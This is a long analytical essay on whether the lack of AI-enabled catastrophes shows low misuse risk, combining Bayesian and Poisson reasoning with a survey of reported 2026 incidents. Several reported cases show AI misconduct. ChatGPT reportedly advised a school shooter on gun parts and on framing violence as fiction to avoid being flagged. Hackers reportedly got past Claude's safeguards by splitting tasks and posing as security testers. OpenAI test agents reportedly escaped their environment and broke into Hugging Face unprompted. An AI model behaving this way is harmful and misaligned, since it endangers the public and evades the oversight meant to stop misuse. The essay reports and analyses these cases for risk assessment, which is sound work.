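# Does the absence of AI-enabled catastrophes show that the risk is low?

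## The argument from a clean record

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass casualties, or to cause very large, widespread damage through a cyberattack. The usual examples are a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, and a criminal or state group that uses AI to break into hospitals, banks or power grids on a scale its human hackers could not manage alone. The definition excludes accidents. It also excludes harm that an AI system causes against the wishes of the people running it, which is covered in a separate literature.

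Concern about misuse grew after chatbots built on large language models reached the public in late 2022. Many of these models run only on their developers' computers, where the developers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Other models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone can download and run these models, and the developer never sees what people do with them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies, so a developer who underestimates its danger can't easily undo the release.

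Some people think the concern is overblown, and a simple observation seems to support them. Years have passed, hundreds of millions of people have used these systems, and the catastrophe hasn't come. With its steps spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems have been widely available for years, to would-be attackers as much as to everyone else.
2. If these systems made a catastrophe much easier to cause, somebody would have caused one by now.
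3. Nobody has.
4. So AI does not make catastrophe much easier, and the risk of catastrophic misuse is low, or at least lower than the warnings suggest.

Step 1 is a claim about exposure, the time during which people who might attempt an attack had access to AI systems able to help them. This can be much shorter than the time since the first chatbots appeared. A model too weak to help an attacker adds nothing to exposure, however long it stays on the market, and a capable model that only a few vetted testers can use adds very little.

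Step 2 is about uplift, which is how much using AI increases an attacker's chance of success, or the harm done, compared with other available means such as a search engine, a textbook or a hired expert. Step 3 is the claim of a clean record, meaning that nobody has observed an event above a stated threshold of harm during a stated period. The threshold matters because someone can easily defend the claim that "no AI-assisted attack has killed a thousand people" while seeming to defend the much stronger claim that "no AI-assisted attack has hurt anyone".

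Step 4 also contains a small logical gap. Even if AI adds nothing to the danger of, say, a deliberately released virus, that danger may already be high.

The strong version of the conclusion is that the risk is negligible, and that governments and companies could reasonably stop worrying about it. The weak version is only that the warnings deserve less credence now than they did before these years without a catastrophe. The weak version is much easier to establish, and it is tempting to establish it and then act as if the strong one were true.

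Both versions are about risk, which depends on how often an event happens and how much harm it does when it happens. In a hypothetical example, an attack has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and would kill a million people. That averages out to 10,000 deaths a year, yet about 90% of decades would pass without an attack. Another kind of attack that happened a hundred times a year and killed ten people each time would constantly be in the news, but it would kill a tenth as many people on average. Years without an attack can put an upper limit on the estimated frequency, but they don't reduce the harm an attack would do.

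The reverse mistake is to treat an outcome as likely because it would be terrible. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns against this and recommends examining capability, likelihood and consequence separately. Its example is from 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it, and found that they could not. Nobody had ever set off an atomic bomb, so the scientists had to study the mechanism rather than rely on a clean record.

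### What sceptics have written

Sceptics rarely write out the four steps for misuse in particular. Much of their published work is a related argument about the track record of doomsayers.

The political scientist John Mueller, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), begins with the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and treats it as the latest in a long line of failed prophecies. After the First World War, with its gas attacks, the British prime minister and many others said the next war would finish European civilization. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells said the end of everything we call life was close, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected still larger wars. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving inescapably towards a strategic nuclear war.

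*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a similar list, which includes a 1964 forecast of an age of famine. It treats the alarm about AI as one more scare of the same kind and says that every earlier one turned out to be mistaken. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that almost all the forecasts of AI "doomers" have failed.

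"Past predictions of doom failed" and "no AI-enabled attack has occurred" rest on different evidence, though they are easy to confuse. Mueller's evidence is a century of statements about war. The clean record covers only the few years in which attackers could have used AI and, as far as anyone knows, did not cause a catastrophe with it. An AI-enabled mass killing next week would end that record, but the prophecies on Mueller's list would still be wrong.

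The track record is a decent reason to start out sceptical of a warning of doom when one knows nothing else about it. But it contains no information about what a particular model can do for a particular terrorist. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* observes that civilization has so far survived every predicted techno-apocalypse, but concedes that readers should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

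Failed forecasts of extinction are also less informative than other failed forecasts, because nobody would be around to record a success. Every extinction forecast that anyone can look back on has failed, whatever the odds were. This doesn't excuse the failed predictions of famine or world war, which would have left plenty of survivors to record them. It also doesn't apply to misuse, since an attack that killed ten thousand people would leave billions of witnesses.

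Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, is probably the best-known sceptic about AI doom, but his stated objections mostly don't rest on the clean record. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with "AI 2027", a forecast from April 2025 in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons by its own decision, with no human attacker involved. The opening also cites the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will extinguish the species.

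Pinker had set out his reasons earlier in the autumn in an open letter to Alexander. The first of them, as Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes it, concerns the nature of intelligence. Doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience, whereas any real system solves some problems well and others badly, and can only learn about the world by observation and experiment. That argument would be exactly as good, or as bad, if terrorists had used AI a dozen times already. (Alexander's reply includes a track-record argument of its own, aimed the other way: he charges that Pinker has underestimated the next generation of language models repeatedly since 2019.)

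People can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still think that someone might use it to kill a great many people. Pinker seems worried about misuse. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, that his open letter treats bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints as serious dangers, and calls for careful safety engineering with independent oversight. An essay in the British magazine Prospect also dismisses the talk of extinction but grants that malign actors could wreak havoc with AI, perhaps even by getting help with bioweapons, though it suggests this would be hard in practice.

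Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a sceptical claim about misuse. It accepts that people could use AI to design deadly and contagious viruses, but says that the risk "is just as real without it" and that the same systems could speed up vaccines. In the terms above, it claims that uplift is roughly zero. If true, this would matter a great deal for open-weight models, because publishing their parameters would give attackers nothing they lacked. But the claim does not rest on the absence of attacks, and researchers can test it without waiting for attacks by giving some volunteers AI help with a difficult task, giving others only the internet, and comparing the results.

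The closest thing to the full argument is about superintelligence. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design a better one, which would design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Mohamed El Louadi writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that sixty years later there have been zero instances of it. He rejects the usual reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He argues that such a long absence requires a "Bayesian update" towards scepticism, which means revising one's probabilities in light of what has been observed. The argument from a clean record applies the same reasoning to AI-enabled mass killing.

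### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

El Louadi is right that the maxim is false as a general rule, though people repeat it as if it were a law of logic.

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that AI makes catastrophe much easier, and $E$ the observation of an AI-enabled catastrophe by now. Before looking, a person's probability for $H$ has to satisfy

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E).$$

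In words, the starting probability of $H$ is a weighted average of the probability the person would give it after seeing a catastrophe and the probability they would give it after seeing none. Everyone agrees that seeing one would raise the probability. Seeing none must then lower it, because if one of the two numbers is above their average, the other must be below it. The lack of catastrophes is therefore relevant evidence for anyone who would take a catastrophe as a sign of danger.

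How far a clean record lowers the probability of $H$ depends on the starting probability and on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that record was if $H$ is true with how probable it was if $H$ is false. Suppose a person starts at 50% on $H$, and suppose for simplicity that if $H$ is false there would almost certainly have been no AI-enabled catastrophe by now. If $H$ implied a 90% chance of at least one visible catastrophe by now, a clean record lowers the person's probability to about 9%. If $H$ implied only a 10% chance, their probability falls to about 47%.

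So the absence of an event is evidence to the degree that the event was expected and that people would have seen it. An X-ray that shows no fracture is good evidence that an arm is intact, unless it shows the other arm. The maxim is a fair warning in cases like that exception. A drop from 50% to 47% technically vindicates the weak version of the argument, but it provides almost no support for the strong version. Even a probability of 9% is not negligible when the possible outcome is mass death.

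This also weakens El Louadi's argument from sixty years without an intelligence explosion. Under any theory, no computer in 1975 could have started one, so its failure to do so was certain in advance and isn't evidence of low risk. Only the years in which an explosion could have happened count, and for recursive self-improvement those are the last few. The record still justifies lowering his estimate of the risk, but by much less than the sixty-year figure suggests.

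### Four conditions

The difficulty is with step 2 of the argument, the claim that somebody would have caused a catastrophe by now. That claim is true only if four conditions are met.

Even if AI made catastrophe much easier, the effect would show only if the world contained enough capable and willing attackers. Suppose a certain kind of attack had a base rate of once in fifty years before AI could have contributed, and AI tripled that rate. The chance of four years without an attack would still be about 79%, compared with 92% if AI had changed nothing. Such a record is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI has tripled the rate.

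A clean record is informative only if exposure has lasted long enough for attackers to hear about a capability, learn to use it, plan and act. Forecasts also need time before they can be tested. In an essay of 12 September 2026, which Homeland Security News Wire discusses, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei raised the possibility that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. A quiet autumn is hardly a test of that forecast, because even the early end of the window falls in March 2027.

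The clean record includes only events that people have noticed and traced to AI. Nobody would overlook ten thousand deaths, but investigators could easily miss a chatbot's role in planning them, especially if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machine. Intruders who broke into a power grid's systems and waited might go entirely unnoticed until they chose to use their access.

**Conditions that persist.** A clean record reflects the models, attackers and defences of the period it covers, and the models in particular change fast. The latest model among El Louadi's data points is o3, a 2025 OpenAI system. Within a year, Alexander was arguing from the abilities of GPT-6. Even a sound inference about o3 would not apply to its successors without a further argument that they are no more useful to an attacker.

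It also matters why no catastrophe has happened. Mueller himself notes that armies almost never used chemical weapons in the Second World War, although people had feared they would. The gas was still dangerous, but something held the armies back. A government that had concluded from the lack of attacks that gas was no threat, and thrown away its masks, would have made a gas attack more attractive. Similarly, if refusals, account bans and police work explain part of AI's clean record, then it is a record of AI with those safeguards in place and offers little reassurance about dropping them.

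## What has and has not happened by December 2026

Step 3 of the argument is that nobody has caused a catastrophe with AI. Anyone checking this first has to decide how bad an event must be to count. For cyberattacks, three thresholds cover most of what people seem to mean:

- The intrusion threshold: attackers use AI to break into somebody else's computer system.
- The essential-service threshold: an AI-assisted attack interrupts something the public depends on, such as water, electricity, hospital care, transport, payments or food.
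- The NotPetya threshold: an AI-assisted attack does as much damage as NotPetya did in 2017.

NotPetya was malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread on its own to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, and made their computers unusable. The usual estimate of the damage is about $10 billion. The hackers had no help from AI, so the attack indicates how much damage people can do without it. An AI-assisted attack of that size would clearly count as catastrophic misuse.

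People need to fix the threshold before they look at the record, because afterwards they can always find one that gives the answer they want. Suppose the worst AI-assisted attack so far did harm $M$. The sentence "no AI-assisted attack has done more harm than $t$" is then true for every $t \geq M$. Someone who picks $t$ after seeing $M$ can make the sentence true whether AI has made attacks much easier or hasn't helped attackers at all. The sentence's being true then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way. For example, a sceptic who would have found an AI-run break-in at a bank alarming in 2023 might say in 2026, after several such break-ins, that only blackouts count. Someone who wants an alarming record can likewise lower $t$ until a scam email written by a chatbot counts as an attack.

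The criteria should also state in advance what role AI must play for an incident to count. A hacker's use of a chatbot to correct the grammar of an email should not count. A reasonable rule is to count a cyberattack if a person directed it, AI did part of the technical work, and a government body or an identified company says so.

For attacks on people, the corresponding choice is a minimum number of deaths. Warnings about biological weapons usually concern thousands of deaths or more, whereas many counts of mass shootings start at four victims.

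### Biological and chemical attacks

There is no public report of a completed mass-casualty attack with a biological or chemical weapon in which AI gave material help. The direct evidence for this is a single news search covering 1 September to late November 2026. It could have missed a small or little-reported case, but it is very unlikely to have missed a large one.

The evidence for the period before September is less direct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists the main developments of the previous year. Its entry on biological weapons does not describe an attack. It says that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice to develop such a weapon.

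A report from November 2026 fits the same pattern. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, sort the risks of advanced AI partly by whether they have already done harm. They find considerable real-world harm from crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems. For catastrophic risks they recommend "forward-looking assessment", since the conditions that could trigger them are still poorly understood. The report is only loosely relevant to bioterrorism, because their catastrophic category mainly covers loss of control over AI systems, although it also includes the spread of dangerous capabilities.

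One case in the autumn's news involved ricin, a poison from castor beans. According to News 5 Cleveland's *New details uncovered in deadly biological weapon case*, federal prosecutors charged a man in East Cleveland, Ohio, with possessing it. He had already served a prison sentence for trying to blow up a bridge in 2012. Police came to his building on 19 September after a neighbour reported gunshots, and they learned about the ricin only because he mentioned it on the way to hospital. The report mentions no attack and no use of AI. The case is not evidence that the risk from AI is high or low, but it is a reminder that people with violent histories sometimes get hold of such substances without any known help from a chatbot.

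### Shootings

The record looks different for conventional weapons. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. The victims were her mother, her brother, and five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school.

According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), ChatGPT gave the shooter advice about making and testing gun parts between June 2025 and February 2026. The article draws on material from her chat history and on unnamed sources. ChatGPT also took part in fantasies about mass shootings, and in one it estimated how many people a gunman might hit. She discussed homemade explosives with it too, but carried out the attack with guns.

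OpenAI had closed one of her accounts in June 2025. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* repeats the magazine's claim that ChatGPT then advised her on a second account to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again. The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Global News about the magazine's article.

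If the reporting is right, AI gave this attacker technical help and probably encouragement, but it is much harder to say how much uplift that provided. People committed school shootings long before chatbots existed, and the reporting doesn't establish that this one would have failed, or killed fewer people, without ChatGPT. The reporting does rule out the claim that AI has played no part in any deadly attack.

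KFBK News Radio's *AI Report* (2026) summarises a study by the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety that cites a second case, a shooting at Florida State University, as evidence that chatbots are making mass shootings worse. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it aided violent acts. The summary doesn't specify what the chatbot contributed, and both accusations come from parties arguing for a position. There may well be other cases, since the news search for shootings also went back only to 1 September.

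Attacks like these should be judged separately from biological ones. A chatbot that helps someone with a gun adds to a danger that was already common, and the number of people a single gunman can kill is limited. The worry about biological weapons is that AI could supply scarce expertise, and that a contagious agent would keep spreading after the attacker had stopped. The eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge are evidence that a determined user can get harmful help from a commercial chatbot, but they are very little evidence of whether the same user could have made a pathogen.

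### Cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002 had used Claude in a September espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* describes the targets as technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and passing it off as routine security testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting the stolen data. Humans stepped in only a handful of times per intrusion.

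The attackers got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic did not name the victims or say how much damage was done. Claude's output sometimes included made-up information, including passwords. The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't easily check it. A company that sells AI might want to play down misuse of its product, but it might also gain from advertising how capable it is.

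In August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated malware against programmable logic controllers made by Siemens. These small industrial computers run equipment such as pumps, and the energy, water and farming industries depend on them. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes the agencies as calling this "an active threat". The agencies said AI helped the attackers write their tools and greatly reduced the skill and time they needed.

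The agencies did not say who the attackers were. They listed equipment damage, safety incidents and disruption of industrial processes as possible consequences of an attack on a poorly protected controller. TechRadar reports no stoppages from this campaign. The warning is good evidence that people are using AI to attack infrastructure, but it provides no evidence yet that they have shut anything down.

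**ARTEX (August 2026 onwards).** ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points. A user types in a goal, and a team of AI agents tries to achieve it. The program has no AI model of its own and connects to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Its developer released it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

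The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, describes criminal and other malicious use since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and many others. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also says the program lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once, which is a claim of substantial uplift in the sense used by the argument from a clean record.

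iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists four campaigns:

| Attackers | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code agents | Three large South Korean banks | Exposure of personal data of about 67,000 people |
| A South Korean gang, seven of whose suspected members are under arrest | More than 90 organisations | Theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX |
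| Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers China-aligned | More than 2,250 customer environments, through the backup service ConnectWise | At least 162 compromised, according to the security firm Huntress |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group according to the security firm CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The FBI document of 13 November describes the ConnectWise attack as enabling "access to" more than 2,250 customers, but the text that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later mentions only "attempted sign-ins". The weaker wording fits better with Huntress's much lower count of 162. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) cites CrowdStrike for about 140 breached targets in 11 days, while iAfrica cites the same firm for at least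 nine. The higher figure may include targets that the hackers probed without getting in. Automation makes attempts so easy that counting them is a bad way to measure harm.

**August 2026: print servers.** In *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, Kumari describes another campaign, which began soon after the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. Attackers used AI to build and test their code and to pick targets, and went after hundreds of organisations. One attacker gained full administrator rights within minutes of first getting in. Google cites the case, and the monitoring firm GreyNoise tracked it. Kumari gives no total for the damage.

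The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October 2026, confirmed it on 26 October and told the public only on 19 November, after the news site Politico first reported it. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes the spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool. He did not name the tool or the attackers. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, citing CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions.

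The disruption lasted more than ten days. The affected services included payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Outlook reportedly kept working (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*). The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, so its own response caused at least some of the disruption.

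It is less clear what the attackers took. Regnier had seen no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a breach affecting some of them. (The quotation in Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) lacks "as a whole", which makes it sound much more reassuring.) A spokesperson told Martin's publication that the Commission had notified affected individuals. Politico reported that the attack might have compromised large amounts of personal data. The investigation was still open in late November.

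On 16 November 2026 Google published the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the third quarter of the year. Its main finding is a system called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on an exposed server. When a software company publishes a security update, exploit_agent works out which flaw the update repairs, writes an attack that uses the flaw and launches it, all without a human operator. The comments in one configuration file were in Russian, and the targets seem to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than a demonstration. There is no public count of the victims.

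Google claims that attackers automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) goes further and describes an attack run from end to end with no human at any stage. Google's narrower claim is safer to rely on, because breaking in is only one part of an intrusion, somebody had to build and start the system, and the configuration file contained the word "pilot".

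The tools also have weaknesses. According to Google, they are fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch. After fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs that didn't work appeared online. Many of them were probably AI-generated.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human attacker was directing them. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), citing OpenAI's statements, reports that the agents used exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities.

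Nobody at OpenAI set out to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse and doesn't count against a clean record on misuse at any threshold. Whether OpenAI was careless is a separate question. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, alleging inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

One possible explanation for the lack of catastrophes is that AI agents do well in artificial tests but fail against real companies. The July incident makes that explanation hard to maintain, at least for the strongest systems, because the agents got into a working company's network without anyone telling them to. But these were experimental agents inside OpenAI, and criminals may have had nothing as good. The incident is therefore evidence about what the technology can do, and adds little or nothing to exposure.

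### Is the record clean?

At the intrusion threshold, the claim that nobody has used AI for a serious cyberattack was already doubtful in November 2025 and is plainly false a year later. The evidence doesn't depend on any one source. AI and security companies have products to sell, and Google announced a new AI defence system along with its findings. Someone who discarded everything from Anthropic, Google, CrowdStrike and Huntress for that reason would still have the FBI's alert and the Commission's admission.

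The essential-service threshold is harder to judge. The Commission lost internal systems for more than a week, which was a problem for staff waiting to be reimbursed for medical bills, but the public did not lose water, power or transport. The attack therefore did not cross the threshold as defined above, which covers services to the public, though it would if any government payroll system counted as an essential service.

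Other attacks in 2026 did hit such services. Daily Sabah's *EU confirms it was targeted in cyberattack through use of AI tools* mentions the Los Angeles transit system in March, US water treatment plants in July, ships bound for the United States in August and the refrigerators of hundreds of French supermarkets in October. Daily Sabah attributes none of the four to AI. For the July attacks, TechRadar mentions signs of Iranian involvement in the case of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, again without any mention of AI. If investigators found that AI did a substantial part of the work in even one of these attacks, the record at this threshold would no longer be clean, and it would have stopped being clean months ago. "Not known to be clean" is the fairest description. (Failed attempts, such as one on a Mexican water utility, don't count here because nothing stopped working.)

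Filling this gap with guesses would be a mistake. In mid-November, around the time of the FBI's alert about ARTEX, Americans went through a Microsoft 365 outage, an hours-long nationwide halt to flights and problems at major banks. Stanton (2026) points out in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of these outages to ARTEX, AI or cyberattacks. Technology experts cited by Daily Sabah blamed rushed efforts to fix newly discovered software flaws. If they are right, defenders caused the outages, so the outages should not be counted as attacks.

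No AI-assisted attack is known to have reached the NotPetya threshold. The largest loss with a dollar figure in Help Net Security's account of Google's findings is $1 million, a ten-thousandth of NotPetya's. That was the bill for AI computing time that criminals had stolen, not damage done by an AI-assisted attack. The theft of 8.2 million records in South Korea is serious, but copying data is very different from disabling thousands of computers at once.

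One recent theft comes much closer in dollars. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) has a headline about the FBI blaming North Korea for stealing a record $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Nothing in the headline links the theft to AI, so for now it doesn't count. If AI turned out to have done much of the hacking, people would disagree about whether a theft from one company is comparable to the destruction of computers at many. The definition of catastrophic misuse requires damage that is both widespread and very large, so a theft from a single exchange would not meet it even at $10 billion, unless the losses spread to other firms and the public.

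## What a period without events can prove

How much the absence of attacks at the highest thresholds proves depends on how likely that absence would have been if attacks were common. We can calculate this probability, at least roughly.

Suppose attacks of some kind happen at an average rate of $r$ a year, and take a period of $T$ years. Divide the period into $n$ short slices. Each slice has a chance of about $rT/n$ of containing an attack, so the chance that no slice contains one is $(1 - rT/n)^n$. As the slices get shorter, this gets closer and closer to

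$$P(\text{no event in } T \text{ years}) = e^{-rT}.$$

Statisticians call this the Poisson model. It assumes that the rate stays constant, that attacks are independent (one attack makes the next neither more nor less likely), and that every attack becomes known. None of this is exactly true of AI misuse, and most corrections make a clean record weaker evidence. Even without them, a short clean record proves very little.

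### The rule of three

One way to use the formula is to ask which rates would have made a clean record surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the borderline rate satisfies

$$e^{-rT} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad rT = \ln 20 \approx 3 \quad\text{and}\quad r \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

Under the rule of three, if no attacks occur over a number of years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about three divided by that number. Four years without an attack therefore allow a rate of up to 0.75 a year, or three attacks every four years. A year and a half allows up to 2 a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one a century would take about 300 years without an attack.

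The rule is best known in medicine, where researchers count patients instead of years. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) states that if none of $n$ patients suffers a complication, the probability of a complication is at most $3/n$, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gall-bladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations in one study and 12 in 100 in another.

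The 95% means that if the rate were above 2 a year, there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting through eighteen months without an attack. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 2 a year. Calculating that probability would also require a starting belief about the rate.

The choice of 95% is also only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives medical researchers a formula that works at any confidence level. In the Poisson model, the upper limit after $T$ years without an attack is $\ln(1/\alpha)/T$ attacks a year, where $\alpha$ is the probability below which a clean record counts as surprising (0.05 for 95% confidence). After a year and a half, the limit is about 3.1 attacks a year at 99% confidence and about 0.46 at 50%.

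A period without events can refute claims that attacks would be frequent. If AI had caused an average of five biological mass killings a year from mid-2025, the chance of seeing none by the end of 2026 would have been about 1 in 1,800. But one such attack every fifty years would still be a very serious danger, and a record this short comes nowhere near ruling out that rate.

The rule gives a worst case rather than a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that puts low-risk heart patients in ordinary wards without monitors. None of the first 100 patients has had a cardiac arrest. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%, and they suggest $2/(5n)$ as a better single estimate, which is 0.4%. They choose this estimate to keep its largest expected error as small as possible. For a record of $T$ years without an attack,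 it becomes $0.4/T$ attacks a year, or about 0.27 after a year and a half. They also warn that combining several upper limits compounds the pessimism. For example, multiplying a 95% upper limit on the number of attempts by a 95% upper limit on their success rate would give a far more pessimistic figure than the "95%" suggests.

A best guess based on zero events can also mislead, as one of their own examples shows. In a national audit, 1 in 100 cases of sepsis ended in an avoidable death. One hospital changed its procedures and then had no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. Their formula gives a risk of 0.8%, which they take to suggest that the changes made patients safer. But if the changes had achieved nothing and the risk was still 1%, the hospital would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths among so few patients, so the evidence for an improvement is very weak.

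### A high rate against a low one

Comparing two rates that are both still possible is often more useful. Suppose mass-casualty biological attacks materially aided by AI occur at either a high rate of 0.2 a year (one every five years) or a low rate of 0.02 a year (one every fifty). Both figures are invented for the example, and the historical frequency of such attacks is a separate question.

The period is 1.5 years, roughly the time since developers first applied their stricter biological-risk safeguards in mid-2025. Counting from the first popular chatbots would give about four years, but the earliest models probably add little exposure.

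At the low rate, the chance of no attack in 1.5 years is $e^{-0.03}$, or 97%. At the high rate it is $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the low rate is therefore

$$\frac{e^{-0.02 \times 1.5}}{e^{-0.2 \times 1.5}} = \frac{0.970}{0.741} = e^{0.27} \approx 1.31.$$

A person who began with even odds on the two rates should now give the high rate a probability of $1/(1 + 1.31)$, or about 43%. A person who began at 90% should now be at 87%, and one who began at 10% should be at 8%. These changes are in the direction sceptics claim, but they are small, so people who disagreed in mid-2025 should still disagree by almost as much.

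The effect on predictions is even smaller. Before the quiet period, the person with even odds put the probability of at least one attack in any given ten years at 52%. After it, they put the probability for the next ten years at 48%. Few policies would make sense at only one of these probabilities.

An attack during the period would have been much more informative than its absence. At least one attack in 1.5 years is nearly nine times as likely at the high rate (26%) as at the low one (3%), so an attack would have raised the person's probability that the high rate is correct from 50% to about 90%. Seeing no attack lowers it only to 43%, because that was the likely outcome at either rate.

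After four quiet years, the likelihood ratio rises to $e^{0.72}$, or about 2.05, and a 50% probability for the high rate falls to about 33%. In general the ratio is $e^{(r_1 - r_2)T}$, where $r_1$ is the higher rate, $r_2$ is the lower rate, and $T$ is the length of the record, so only the difference between the rates and the length of the record matter. In this example, reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 17 quiet years. If the dispute is between one attack in fifty years and one in five hundred, the ratio after 1.5 quiet years is 1.03, which is practically no evidence.

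### Why the starting belief matters so much

Real uncertainty covers more than two rates. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which spreads a person's belief over all the possible rates, and then updates it on the record. For the Poisson model there is a convenient family of priors that amount to having already seen $a$ events in $b$ years. After $T$ more years with $k$ events, the estimated rate is

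$$\frac{a + k}{b + T}.$$

When $k$ is zero, the top of this fraction comes entirely from the prior. The record can only lengthen the period by which the person divides the number of events they assumed before looking at it.

Statisticians have tried to find priors that express ignorance, so that the estimate depends mainly on the data. A flat prior ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) treats all rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior ($a = 1/2$, $b = 0$), also standard, gives consistent answers whether people measure the rate of attacks or the average time between them. After 1.5 years without an event, the flat prior gives an estimate of 0.67 attacks a year and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.33. If there had been ten attacks, the estimates would have been 7.3 and 7.0, and the choice of prior would have mattered little.

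| Years without an event | 95% upper limit, rule of three | Estimate, flat prior | Estimate, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 a year | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |

More quiet years lower both estimates, but the flat prior's estimate stays twice as high as the other, even after three centuries.

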